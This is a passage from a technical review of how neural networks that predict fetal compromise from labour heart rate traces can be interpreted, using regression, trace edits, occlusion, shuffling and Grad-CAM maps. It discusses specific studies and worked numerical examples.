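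The heart rate recordings came from 51,449 births at an Oxford hospital between 1993 and 2012, all at 36 weeks or later. In 452 of these births the baby was severely compromised, which meant stillbirth during labour, death soon after birth, seizures, brain dysfunction (encephalopathy), or resuscitation followed by more than two days in intensive care. The hospital monitored only births it considered high-risk. The network received just the first 20 minutes of each recording, from around the start of labour, and predicted whether the baby would be compromised.

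Asfaw and colleagues removed implausible values, filled the gaps with an autoregressive model, which estimates missing values from the surrounding signal, and reduced the trace to one value every four seconds, giving the network 300 numbers per birth. The best design ran five convolutional layers in parallel with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, so unlike global average pooling, it can take the order of events into account. Because compromised babies were so rare, they cut extra segments from the first hour of those babies' recordings and gave errors on them 14 times the weight in training.

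The test set had 68 compromised births and 7,704 others. Ten trained versions of the network had an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the convolutional layers alone. Versions that used an image of the signal's frequencies scored 0.59 to 0.61, with or without the original trace. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the other births, the network found 20% of the compromised babies, which is about 14 correct flags and 385 false ones.

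An AUC of 0.68 is much lower than the results of Park and colleagues, but their network had to reproduce clinicians' grades of the traces it was given. Predicting a baby's condition from 20 minutes of trace from the start of labour is much harder, since most of the harm probably happens later.

### Variability and baseline in the Oxford data

Asfaw and colleagues then sorted the test segments by predicted risk into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and counted how many in each group had a short-term variability of 3 milliseconds or less. They did the same for the baseline, with a cut-off of 150 beats per minute. The percentages here are calculated from their counts and add up to 100 across each row.

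| Feature of the segment | Lowest-risk quarter | Middle half | Highest-risk quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV of 3 ms or less | 99 (12%) | 401 (49%) | 321 (39%) |
| STV above 3 ms | 1,796 (27%) | 3,360 (50%) | 1,561 (23%) |
| Baseline labelled 150 or above | 1,613 (24%) | 3,564 (53%) | 1,580 (23%) |
| Baseline labelled below 150 | 282 (36%) | 195 (25%) | 301 (39%) |

If risk were unrelated to a feature, every row would show roughly 25%, 50% and 25%. Among segments with low STV, 39% are in the highest-risk quarter and only 12% in the lowest. This is the clinically expected direction, and it means more here than it would for LARA because the network wasn't trained on graders' judgments that low variability is a bad sign. It must have learned either the sign itself or something associated with it from the babies' outcomes. Each birth also contributes only one test segment, so dependence between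 segments is hardly a problem.

The link is modest, however. Most segments with low STV (61%) are outside the highest-risk quarter. Of the 1,882 segments inside it, only 321 (17%) have low STV, so the network must have ranked most of them there for other reasons. Quiet sleep may also account for some of the low STV values.

The counts in Asfaw and colleagues' paper show a U-shaped link between the baseline and the network's risk scores, although the paper concludes that there appears to be no association. Of the 778 segments in the smaller baseline group, 36% are in the lowest-risk quarter, 39% are in the highest and only 25% are in the two middle quarters combined. With that many segments, chance can't plausibly explain such a small share in the middle. A search for a steady rise or fall would miss this pattern.

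The labels of the two groups also appear to be swapped. As printed, they would mean that 90% of the fetuses had a baseline of 150 or more. Lovers, Ugwumadu and Georgieva (2022), in *Cardiotocography and Clinical Risk Factors in Early Term Labor*, analysed the first hour of 27,927 recordings made at the same hospital between 2001 and 2010. The typical baseline was 135, and only about 8% of fetuses were at 150 or above. The smaller group in the Oxford test set makes up 10%, so it is almost certainly the one with the fast baselines. The cell counts seem reliable, because the totals for each risk group agree with those for STV to within two segments.

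With the labels corrected, a fast baseline occurs in 15% of the lowest-risk quarter, 5% of the middle half and 16% of the highest-risk quarter. The high rate in the highest-risk quarter makes clinical sense, because Lovers and colleagues found that severely compromised babies more often had baselines of 150 or more. By the same finding, fast baselines should be rare in the lowest-risk quarter, but they are almost as common there.

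One possible explanation is that the network treats a fast baseline differently depending on what accompanies it. It might score the risk higher when a fast baseline occurs with low variability, but lower when the fetus is very active and has many accelerations. Asfaw and colleagues tabulated STV and baseline separately, so their data can't test this. Tabulating them together would be an easy first check.

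### Signal loss and the limits of a small correlation

Asfaw and colleagues also checked whether the network's predicted risk depended on missing data. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of two quantities and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between the risk and the share of missing signal was 0.10 in the compromised babies and 0.14 in the others. For the length of the longest gap, it was 0.12 and 0.13 respectively, and for the number of gaps and the position of the longest gap, it was below 0.10. They call these correlations weak and conclude that the predictions are largely independent of signal loss.

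A correlation of 0.14 does sound small. But the correlation between the predicted risk and the outcome it was trained to predict is even smaller. One can calculate it from the AUC and the share p of compromised babies:

correlation = √12 × (AUC − 0.5) × √(p × (1 − p))

With 68 compromised babies among 7,772, p is 0.0087 and the result is 3.46 × 0.18 × 0.093 = 0.058. By this measure, the network's risk score follows signal loss about twice as closely as it follows severe compromise.

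That comparison is biased against the network because the outcome is so rare that nearly all births share the same value, which limits how high the correlation can go. Even a perfect network, with an AUC of 1, would reach a correlation of only 0.16. The correlation with signal loss has no such limit because signal loss varies from birth to birth.

A fairer comparison expresses both as AUCs. Only the correlations are available, so this requires assuming that risk and signal loss follow a bivariate normal distribution. A correlation of 0.14 then means that, in a random pair of segments, the one with more missing signal gets the higher risk about 55% of the time. The 0.9% of segments with the most missing signal, a group as rare as severe compromise, would get a higher risk than the rest about 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the compromised babies.

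So signal loss can't explain most of what the network does, and in that sense Asfaw and colleagues are right. But its influence, or that of something linked to it, isn't negligible compared with the network's modest ability to predict the outcome. The correlation of 0.14 is based on over 7,700 births and is far too large to be due to chance. The 0.10 among the compromised babies is based on only 68 births, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Spearman's correlation can also miss a U-shaped link, like the one with the baseline.

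### Matching and regression

Asfaw and colleagues describe their comparison with STV and baseline as concept attribution, a term for methods for finding the features that most influence a network's decision. But their counts show only an association, which can arise even if the network doesn't use STV.

Suppose a network responds only to the baseline and flags 80% of segments with a fast baseline and 20% of all others. If 40 of 100 segments with low STV have a fast baseline, it flags 32 of those and 12 of the remaining 60, for a total of 44. If only 10 of 100 segments with normal STV have a fast baseline, it flags 8 of those and 18 of the remaining 90, for a total of 26. Low STV therefore appears to raise the risk considerably, although the network does not use STV.

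Matching segments by baseline reveals the error. The network flags 80% of segments with a fast baseline and 20% of the others, regardless of whether STV is low or normal. Researchers can do the same with real data by comparing segments that differ in STV but are alike in baseline, signal loss and other features.

The list should also include the stage of pregnancy and of labour. Zizzo and colleagues note that gestational age has an important effect on variability. *Time-Dependent Association Between Cardiotocographic Features and Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* reports that all the features studied changed with the time left until delivery. That time is unknown during labour, but it can be used for matching in stored data.

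Matching on many features at once soon runs out of similar segments. Regression uses all of them by fitting an equation such as

logit = b₀ + b₁ × STV + b₂ × baseline + b₃ × signal loss

The coefficient b₁ estimates the difference in logit between two segments that have the same baseline and signal loss but differ in STV by one millisecond. For the example network that responds only to the baseline, b₁ would be close to zero if the equation described the baseline's effect correctly. A straight-line term for the baseline would miss the U-shape in the Oxford data, so the equation would need a curve or separate baseline ranges. It could also include the product of STV and baseline, to test whether the effect of one depends on the other.

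The same approach would have made LARA's output analysis far more informative. Lin and colleagues could have used the experts' deductions for each sign as separate terms in a mixed-effects regression, which would also account for the repeated segments from each fetus. This would have indicated which signs the network's scores were associated with, although with only 62 abnormal segments, the estimates for rarer signs would have been imprecise.

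Regression still has trouble separating the effects of signs that nearly always occur together, because very few segments show one without the other. It also corrects only for measured features, and only as well as they were measured. If the network responds to the exact shape of the decelerations, and that shape tends to occur with low STV, the STV coefficient b₁ will still include part of the shape's effect. Changing a trace's variability while keeping its decelerations the same would separate the effect of variability from that of the decelerations.

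## Editing the trace and measuring how the score changes

A researcher can easily change one property of a stored trace, for example by halving its variability, without changing the others, whereas nobody can halve the variability of a fetus's heart rate without affecting the rest of its physiology. The researcher runs the network on the original trace and the edited copy and compares the two scores. The network is the same in both runs, so any difference must come from the edit.

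### The calculation

The sensitivity to an edit is the change in the logit:

Δ = logit(edited trace) − logit(original trace)

The logit measures the change better than the risk score, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Adding 0.8 to the logit raises a risk of 0.18 to 0.33 but a risk of 0.95 only to 0.98.

Shifting the baseline means adding a constant to every sample. Scaling the variability takes more care. If one shrinks everything around the baseline by half, the decelerations shrink by half too. It is better to split the trace into a baseline b, slower events e (accelerations and decelerations) and a rapid remainder r, and to scale only the remainder:

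edited trace = b + e + k × r

Setting k = 0.5 halves the size of the fluctuations and keeps the depth of the decelerations. Inserting a deceleration means subtracting a dip with a chosen depth, descent time and recovery time from the trace. Deleting one means adding the dip back while leaving the small fluctuations in place.

Raising a trace's baseline from 140 to 170 beats per minute by adding 30 to every value preserves the variability in beats per minute but cuts the short-term variability in milliseconds by about a third. This is because one extra beat per minute shortens the interval between heartbeats by about 3.1 milliseconds at 140 beats per minute, but by only 2.1 at 170. Researchers have to choose which measure of variability to hold constant, and should ideally try both.

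An edit needs to be tested on more than one trace because its effect can depend on the rest of the recording. An average Δ near zero could mean that the network does not use the feature, or that the edit raises the score in half of the traces and lowers it in the others. The share of traces in which Δ has the expected sign is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

### An invented dose-response example

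Suppose a 20-minute trace has a baseline of 140 beats per minute, a variability of 12 beats per minute, three accelerations and no decelerations, and the network's logit for it is −1.5. The changes in logit in this table are invented.

| Edit | What a clinician would expect | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the baseline to 150, 170 or 180 | No change at 150, then a rise | +0.1 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
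| Lower the baseline to 130, 115 or 95 | No change until below 110, then a rise | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Reduce the variability to 9, 6 or 3 | No change at 9 or 6, then a rise | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Insert a one-minute late deceleration 15, 30 or 45 beats deep | A rise that grows with depth | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Delete one, two or all three accelerations | A rise, mainly once fewer than two remain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

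This network responds to late decelerations and low variability much as a clinician would, but accelerations don't affect its score. It responds correctly to fast baselines but not to slow ones. A baseline of 95 beats per minute should worry a clinician, yet it gets the lowest score in the table. A researcher who tested only faster baselines would have missed this error.

Edits can also be combined. If a baseline of 170 adds 0.9 to the score and a variability of 3 adds 0.8, but together they add 3.0, the extra 1.3 is an interaction. Combined edits could test whether such an interaction explains the U-shaped link in the Oxford data, where Asfaw and colleagues' network gave many traces with fast baselines either very high or very low risks. If it does, raising the baseline by 30 beats should increase the score in quiet traces and lower it in active ones.

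### Hiding part of the trace

Occlusion hides one stretch of the trace at a time and records the change in score, Δ, for each position. A clinician would expect hiding a deceleration to lower the score, which would mean the deceleration was raising it. Hiding an acceleration should raise the score or leave it unchanged. Because occlusion doesn't require a list of clinical features, it can also reveal that a network responds to something nobody thought to measure.

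Hiding a short segment of the trace works better for testing brief events than lasting states. If variability is low for 20 minutes, hiding 30 seconds leaves 19 and a half minutes of low variability, and the score may hardly move even if variability drives it. Repeated events cause a similar problem. In a trace with five late decelerations, hiding any one of them may change the score little because the other four are enough to keep it high.

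The change in score can depend more on the values that fill the hidden stretch than on the values they replace. The toy trace 140, 140, 140, 125, 110, 110, 125, 140 had a logit of 0.75. Replacing its four low samples with 140 removes the dip and gives a logit of −2, so Δ is −2.75 and the dip correctly appears to raise the risk. Replacing them with zeros raises the average fall to 46.7 and the average rise to 23.3, which gives a logit of 9.67. Δ is then about +8.9, and the dip wrongly appears to lower the risk.

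LARA's training data stored gaps as zeros, so a window of zeros would resemble signal loss. The resulting Δ would combine the effect of losing a deceleration with the effect of gaining a gap. One remedy is to place zeros of the same length over an uneventful stretch and subtract the resulting change. In the toy network, zeroing four samples of a flat trace at 140 changes the logit by about +11.7, and subtracting this from 8.9 gives the correct −2.75, allowing for rounding. The correction is exact here only because the two traces are identical once the zeros are in. It would be approximate in real recordings, where the surroundings differ.

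### Removing the contractions

If a network also receives the contraction signal, a cruder edit is to delete that channel. In *Large Language Models Surpass Domain-Specific Architectures for Cardiotocography*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2025) trained a wide range of networks on 23,127 twenty-minute segments recorded before labour in Oxford. They tested them on 2,500 others, 700 of which came from pregnancies that ended in stillbirth, death within a day of birth, or asphyxia. They set the contraction channel to zero in the test segments without retraining the networks. In a separate test, they cut each recording into ten-second pieces and shuffled the pieces.

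The networks included a 1D SE-ResNet, the design that Park and colleagues used in South Korea. Like LARA, it combines residual blocks with squeeze-and-excitation layers. The table compares its AUC with those of a much smaller convolutional network and Llama-8B, a language model that received the trace as text.

| Network | Intact | Contractions set to zero | Time shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D SE-ResNet | 0.833 or 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.675 |
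| Small convolutional network | 0.833 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
| Llama-8B (text) | 0.849 or 0.852 | 0.749 | 0.813 |

The paper gives two scores for the intact SE-ResNet, 0.833 in the main comparison and 0.824 in the shuffling test, so the score drops by either 0.018 or 0.009 without contractions. Both drops are small and below the 3% to 10% range that Wong and colleagues give for all networks.

These recordings were made before labour, when contractions are few, so the small loss doesn't show that the SE-ResNet would perform as well without the contraction channel during labour. The AUC also doesn't change when every segment's score shifts by the same amount. If zeroing the channel had added 1 to every logit, many more segments would have crossed the alarm threshold. The AUC would have stayed the same, but the average Δ would have shown the increase.

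Removing the contraction signal could move the score in either direction. Without it, a clinician can't confirm that a deceleration is late, so the trace might look less worrying or just less certain. Shifting the contraction signal by 30 seconds relative to the heart rate would be a more specific test, because it can turn an early deceleration into a late one without changing the shape of either signal. When it does, a network that uses the timing should give the trace a higher score.

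Sato, Hirono and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison and verification of detection accuracy for late deceleration*, trained one network with contractions and another without, rather than removing contractions from a trained network's input. They used the public Czech database, in which two obstetricians identified 86 recordings with late decelerations and 440 without, and took a three-minute window from each. The network with contractions reached an AUC of 0.928, and the one without reached 0.896.

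Zeroing a channel shows how much a trained network depends on it, whereas training without the channel shows how well a network can do with the remaining inputs. A network trained without contractions may learn substitutes for them, such as the gradual slope of a late deceleration. The network trained with contractions may therefore have relied on them even though the gap in AUC is small.

It also does not show that the heart rate alone is enough to recognise that a deceleration is late. Sato and colleagues centred the window on the lowest point of the deceleration in the positive cases, but chose it at random in the others. Many of the negative windows probably contained no deceleration, so a network could do well by detecting any large dip near the middle. Variable decelerations are a harder test. Of 21 recordings with these, the heart-rate network correctly rejected 14 and the network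 with contractions only 10. The heart-rate network mistook a third of them for late decelerations, compared with 15% of all the negative cases (65 of 440). In 33 of those 65 false alarms, the heart rate signal was intermittently interrupted, which suggests that the network can mistake gaps for decelerations.

Sato and colleagues conclude that the difference in accuracy was not significant, but their test compared the networks' average outputs, which can be the same even when accuracy is very different. With 86 positive cases, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gap of 0.032 could be real or due to chance.

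They also tested both networks on 23 recordings with an unreadable contraction signal and a heart rate pattern that looked like a late deceleration. The AUC was 0.833 for the network that used only heart rate and 0.823 for the one that also used contractions. This is reassuring for practical use, since poor contraction signals are common. But the obstetricians had chosen these cases by the shape of the heart rate, which is the only thing the heart-rate network could have learned.

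### Shuffling time

Cutting the trace into pieces and shuffling them destroys the order of events but keeps every value. The mean heart rate and overall spread stay exactly the same, but shuffling breaks up any deceleration longer than a piece. A clinician could still estimate the average rate from a shuffled trace but could hardly classify its decelerations, so there is no clinical reason to expect Δ to be positive or negative. The useful result is how much accuracy the network keeps on shuffled traces.

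Shuffling can reveal little about a network with global average pooling, because the pooling ignores the order of the filters' responses. If each response depends on a much shorter stretch than a shuffled piece, nearly all responses stay the same, and so does the score. The toy filter spans three samples, so with ten-second pieces of 40 samples, only about 5% of its positions cross a join. Any large change in such a network's score would have to come from the joins. But a deep network such as LARA's can respond to order before pooling, within the wider receptive fields of its last layers.

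The joins between shuffled pieces seriously disturb the trace. For example, a deceleration might fall by 30 beats per minute over 30 seconds and recover over the next 30 seconds. Shuffling cuts it into six pieces and scatters them, usually among stretches of normal baseline. The pieces keep their original gentle slopes, which total 60 beats per minute of change, but the sudden jumps at their edges add another 180. A smooth late deceleration thus becomes a series of abrupt steps that look more like recording errors than anything a fetal heart does.

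The SE-ResNet's AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.675 in the shuffling test. The model may have relied on patterns longer than ten seconds, or the jumps created by shuffling may have disrupted its predictions. Wong and colleagues also masked random segments in the same test, so some of the drop may come from missing data. They warn that the decline can't be attributed to the loss of temporal order alone, because the procedure may also disrupt statistical patterns that don't depend on order.

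More surprisingly, the small convolutional network's AUC fell by only 0.017. This network received one sample every two seconds, so a ten-second piece held five samples, while its first filters spanned seven. Every position of those filters therefore crossed at least one join between pieces, yet the AUC barely changed, so the network can't have relied much on the shape of whole decelerations to rank the segments. It more likely used the level of the heart rate and the size of its fluctuations. Its AUC on intact traces was 0.833, the same as the SE-ResNet's, so two networks can be equally accurate while relying on quite different properties of the trace.

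Repeating the shuffling test with pieces of ten seconds, one minute and five minutes would help separate the effect of changing the order from the effect of the joins, because longer pieces create fewer joins. Researchers could also cut the trace only where the values on both sides of each new join will match. If accuracy recovers without the jumps, the change in order was not the main cause of the drop.

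### Edited traces that resemble nothing in the training data

The main weakness of all these experiments is that editing can produce traces unlike the training data. Shuffled traces are an extreme case. Training shapes a network's output only for traces like those in the training set, so the output is largely arbitrary for a trace with no variability at all or a deceleration with sharp corners. The score may then change because the trace is unusual and not because the edited feature matters.

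*Generative Reconstruction of Reduced-Lead ECG for Arrhythmia Classification*, a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The classification score was 0.476 with all the real leads. It fell to 0.307 when the missing leads were replaced with zeros, and to 0.424 when they were replaced with signals from a diffusion model, which generates a realistic signal step by step from noise. The drop in score was about three times as large with zeros (0.169) as with realistic replacements (0.052), although the replacements contained no new measurements of the patient.

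A simple check is to train a second classifier to distinguish edited traces from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the edits have left marks that the network being tested could also respond to.

Part of a trace can be replaced with a realistic reconstruction instead of zeros. FHRFormer, developed by Engan and colleagues, is trained to fill in hidden stretches of the trace from the signal on both sides. Its training penalises errors in frequency content as well as in values, to preserve the variability. The average error grew from 0.0040 for hidden pieces of 15 seconds to 0.0435 for pieces of four minutes. If 1 on that scale stands for 220 beats per minute, these errors are about 1 and 10 beats per minute. Short windows are therefore much safer to fill than long ones. If a window covers only the bottom of a deceleration, the model may reproduce the deceleration, so the window has to include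 the descent and the recovery.

Another Oxford system can be used to test the effect of recording errors separately. In *CleanCTG*, Wong, Albert and Jones (2025) took 81,840 clean ten-minute segments and inserted gaps, spikes, stretches of the mother's heart rate, and halved or doubled rates. Each clean segment and its corrupted copy differ only in the inserted error, so running any network on both gives its Δ for that error. Wong and colleagues also trained a model to correct these errors and tested it on 933 real recordings. After cleaning, the Dawes-Redman system, a standard computer analysis of the trace, correctly passed 82.7% of the normal recordings, up from 80.7%, and its median time to a decision fell by a third.

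A generative model can also edit the trace. Tolladay, Albert and Jones (2025), in *Predicting Fetal Outcomes from Cardiotocography Signals Using a Supervised Variational Autoencoder*, trained a network that compresses a five-minute trace into a set of numbers, predicts the pregnancy outcome from them and rebuilds the trace. They looked for directions in these numbers that were associated with a clinical feature, moved along each one and rebuilt the trace at every step. The baseline changed clearly, but changes to other properties were subtle or affected several features at once, so the method can't yet edit variability cleanly. They also moved up to ten standard deviations from the average, where few if any real traces lie. The rebuilt traces tend to be too smooth, so it is fairer to compare an edited reconstruction with an unedited one than with the original trace.

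Studies of adult ECGs and brain recordings offer further examples to follow. A counterfactual is an input altered to show what would have to be different for the output to change. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) describes a way to generate counterfactual waveforms and applies it to eight networks. Six of these estimate simple quantities, such as the height of a wave or the time between beats, so researchers know in advance which part of the waveform should change. Similarly, an editing method for fetal traces could first be tested on a network trained to estimate the baseline. If the edited traces differed from the originals mainly in their variability, the method would be unreliable.

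An explanation can use real recordings instead of invented ones. Zannotti and colleagues (2026), in *COunterfactual Reasoning for Temporal EXplanations*, explain seizure detection by retrieving relevant past recordings, and Mozolewski, Bayrak and Nalepa (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, use typical examples to guide their edits. A retrieved recording is realistic by definition, but it differs from the original in many ways at once, so it loses the main advantage of an edit. Editing a table of measurements avoids the need to produce a realistic waveform. *Use of What-if Scenarios to Help Explain Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reports explanations for labour outcomes that change two or three attributes on average. This approach can't be applied directly to a network whose input is the trace.

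Simulation gives the most control. In *A mathematical model to simulate the cardiotocogram during labor. Part A*, Jongen, van der Hout-van der Jagt and colleagues calculate the heart rate from the contractions by modeling blood flow, oxygen supply and the fetus's reflexes, and they reproduce late decelerations. A researcher could strengthen the simulated contractions and get decelerations of matching depth and timing. In *Cardiotocography Modeling via Transfer Entropy Bottleneck to Predict Intrapartum Fetal Deterioration*, Shamsi, Kuzniewicz and colleagues instead trained a model on data to forecast the next two minutes of heart rate from the preceding heart rate and contractions. They used it to detect acidosis, but such a model might also generate heart rates that match an edited contraction signal.

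Simulated signals also let researchers hold an obvious cue constant. In *The potential of convolutional neural networks for identifying neural states*, Rodriguez, He and Tan (2023) generated brain signals whose waves were either rounded or pointed but equally strong at their main frequency, so a network had to use the shape to tell them apart. They varied the noise from half to five times the strength of the signal. But they trained their networks on the simulated signals, so the study shows only what such networks can learn. To find out what a network trained on patients has learned, researchers would have to feed simulated traces into that network, and the problem of unfamiliar inputs returns if the simulation is too clean.

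Retraining the network with randomly blanked windows and contraction signals makes blanks at test time resemble its training data. But the result then describes the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. For example, a network trained on traces with randomly shifted baselines and unchanged labels learns to ignore the baseline, so a later test would find it insensitive to tachycardia for that reason alone.

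## How Grad-CAM maps are computed on a heart rate trace and what they show

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is a way to explain a score without editing the trace. It uses the network's internal responses to estimate how much each moment contributed to the score, and the software colours the trace accordingly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for photographs, and Lin and colleagues applied it to LARA's heart rate traces.

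### From gradients to colours

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces a row of responses over time, called a channel. Let a_k(t) be the response of channel k at position t, and T the number of positions. The calculation has six steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the logit for every response, g_k(t) = ∂logit/∂a_k(t). This is how fast the logit rises as that response grows.
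2. Average each channel's gradients over time to get the channel's weight, α_k = (1/T) × Σ_t g_k(t).
3. At each position, multiply every channel's response by the channel's weight and add up the results: L(t) = Σ_k α_k × a_k(t).
4. Replace negative values of L(t) with zero.
5. Stretch the row of values to the length of the input by interpolation.
6. Divide by the largest value, so that the map runs from 0 to 1.

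Selvaraju and colleagues included the fourth step to show only the parts of an image that support the chosen class. Without it, their maps were worse at locating objects.

In *SignalGrad-CAM*, Pe, Buonocore and colleagues write out the same calculation for one-dimensional signals. They note that many software packages take the gradient of the network's output, which is often a probability rather than the logit. For a network with a single risk score p, this multiplies every gradient by p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a risk of 0.99. The final rescaling cancels this factor, so the colours stay the same, but if maps were compared before rescaling, those for the most confident predictions would look the weakest.

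### A map that adds up to the score

The gradients are very simple in a network like LARA, where average pooling and one output layer follow the last convolutional block. With output weights w_k and a constant b, the logit is

logit = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/T) × Σ_t a_k(t)

Raising one response by 1 raises its channel's average by 1/T and the logit by w_k/T. The gradient is therefore the same at every position, and averaging it over time changes nothing. Before negative values are removed, the map is

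L(t) = (1/T) × Σ_k w_k × a_k(t)

and its values add up over time to the logit minus the constant. Apart from the factor 1/T, which rescaling removes, this is the class activation map that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had already proposed for networks of this type.

Here is an example with two channels and four positions. The first channel responds to decelerations and has an output weight of 1. The second responds to accelerations and has a weight of −0.5. The constant is −2.

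| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration channel | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Acceleration channel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Weighted sum | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Negative values removed | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The channels average 3 and 4, so the logit is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the risk is 0.27. The channel weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and −0.5/4 = −0.125. The weighted sums in the third row use these weights and add up to 1, which is the logit minus the constant.

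For a network with this structure, the map divides the logit exactly among the positions of the last layer if negative values are kept. This would apply to LARA if Lin and colleagues computed the map from the output of the last block, just before pooling. It doesn't apply to networks that process the order of events after the convolutions. Pe and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, on four networks that recognise human movements. In their examples, the two methods produced almost identical maps for the purely convolutional networks but different maps for the two networks that also had LSTM layers.

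### What the colours leave out

In the example, the accelerations lowered the logit by 2, which reduced the predicted risk from 0.73 to 0.27. In the finished map, position 4 has the same colour as a stretch with no influence, even though it greatly lowered the predicted risk. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest making a second map, with the sign of the gradients reversed, to show the evidence against a class. Its values here would be 0.5, 0, 0, 1. A single map with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones would also work.

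Rescaling each trace separately hides how strong the evidence is. Suppose a second trace has the same accelerations but only a trivial dip, so that the deceleration channel is 0, 0.8, 0.4, 0. The logit is now −3.7 and the risk is 0.024. The weighted sums are −0.5, 0.2, −0.4 and −1. Removing the negative values leaves only the 0.2, and dividing by the maximum turns it into 1. The trivial dip is then as red as the deep deceleration in the first trace, although it contributed a tenth as much.

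A Grad-CAM map can be clear even for a class the network has practically ruled out. Selvaraju and colleagues made invisible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99%. The probability of "tiger cat" was about 10⁻¹⁶, yet the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness, which is fair for a method of locating objects. A clinician, however, has to read the map together with the risk score, because a red patch can appear at any level of risk.

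States such as low variability are harder to show than brief events such as decelerations. Suppose the last layer has 75 positions and low variability adds 0.04 to the logit at each of them, for a total of 3. A deceleration that covers five positions adds another 0.4 at each, for a total of 2. Low variability contributes more to the score, but when the map is rescaled by dividing by its largest value, 0.44, the deceleration has a value of 1 and the rest of the trace has a value of 0.09, which is almost colourless. Some software also subtracts the smallest value before dividing, which removes the contribution of low variability from the map.

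A lack of accelerations may not appear in the map. In the first example, removing all the accelerations raises the risk from 0.27 to 0.73 because nothing offsets the deceleration any more. But the map changes only from 0, 1, 0.25, 0 to 0, 1, 0.5, 0. It doesn't highlight the missing accelerations because they contribute zero at every position.

### How precisely a map can point

Convolutional networks usually shorten the signal as it passes through their layers. LARA has five stages, but Lin and colleagues don't state how much each one shortens the trace. If each stage halves the length, the 2,400 samples are reduced to 75 positions, one for every eight seconds. Residual networks often halve the signal once more in a first layer, which would leave 38 positions of about 16 seconds each. Interpolation then spreads these values over 2,400 samples, which makes the colours change smoothly along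 the trace but adds no detail.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found that higher-resolution maps located objects in photographs more reliably. They removed some of the last layers of an image network called GoogLeNet, which increased the resolution of its maps from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 positions. After retraining, the network failed to locate the object in 43.0% of images, down from 49.3%, but its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

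An eight-second position also draws on much more than eight seconds of trace. If each of LARA's 13 blocks has just one layer with filters wider than a single sample, and the halving happens at the start of each stage, filters three samples wide would give every final position a receptive field of 243 samples, or about a minute. Filters 16 samples wide would give 1,816 samples, or seven and a half of the ten minutes. LARA's squeeze-and-excitation layers extend this further, because they adjust every response using averages over the whole window. A red patch therefore marks where the last layer responded, but the cause of that response may be some distance away in the trace.

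Pe and colleagues point out that if a network also receives the contraction signal, a one-dimensional map still gives all input signals the same colour at each time step. A red patch on a late deceleration could therefore come from the dip in heart rate, the contraction before it, or the delay between them.

### LARA's two example traces

Lin and colleagues show maps for two ten-minute traces, one normal and one abnormal. Each data point has a map value from 0 to 1, which they call the cam value, and higher values appear redder. They report that the network focuses on accelerations and decelerations in both traces. Obstetricians also look for these events, so Lin and colleagues take the maps as evidence that the network has learned relevant features.

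Two traces can't show how often this happens, and Lin and colleagues don't say how they chose them. They also don't measure how much of the red falls on accelerations, decelerations or the rest of the trace. Having the obstetricians mark these events in advance, then measuring the overlap across all 844 test segments, would have been far more informative.

According to Lin and colleagues, the normal trace has more decelerations and higher variability, while the abnormal one has low variability and few recognisable decelerations. The obvious clinical reason to worry about the abnormal trace is therefore its low variability, which is a sustained state rather than a brief event. The map can't show whether the network detected it, because most of the colour would fall on the few events in the trace either way. The normal trace is also hard to interpret, since decelerations should count against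 it. If the map explains the risk score, red decelerations would mean that they raised the risk, but not by enough to make the trace abnormal. That would be clinically reasonable, but the map alone doesn't show how much they raised it.

Even when a map marks the right part of a heart rate trace, it does not show which property of that part mattered. The depth of a deceleration, its slope, the variability within it and any signal loss at its lowest point all occur in the same few seconds. Location was more informative when Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs, because a face and a stethoscope are in different parts of a picture. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the images by gender and retrained the network, accuracy on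 new images rose from 82% to 90%.

### Red accelerations in the false alarms

Lin and colleagues also looked at three of LARA's 148 false alarms. They report that false alarms often occur in normal traces with many accelerations, and that the Grad-CAM maps highlight those accelerations.

Accelerations are reassuring under the rubric. Lin and colleagues describe the cam value as a point's contribution to the final prediction value, which in LARA is the risk. Negative values are removed, so only points that raise the predicted risk can be red. Red accelerations in a false alarm therefore suggest that a healthy sign raised the network's predicted risk. If a clinically meaningful feature must also be used in the clinically right direction, this is evidence against the claim that the network learned such features, even though the map marks exactly the events an obstetrician would look at.

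If the maps instead explained the "normal" class, red accelerations would support a normal grade, as they should. But the maps would then show why the risk wasn't even higher, without explaining the false alarms. Neither reading is evidence that the network flagged these traces for a good reason.

There is a plausible way for a network to make this mistake. Every acceleration ends with a fall in heart rate, which can look like the start of a deceleration. The toy network with one filter for falls and one for rises gave a risk of 0.68 for a dip of 30 beats per minute. For an acceleration of the same size,

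140, 140, 155, 170, 170, 155, 140, 140

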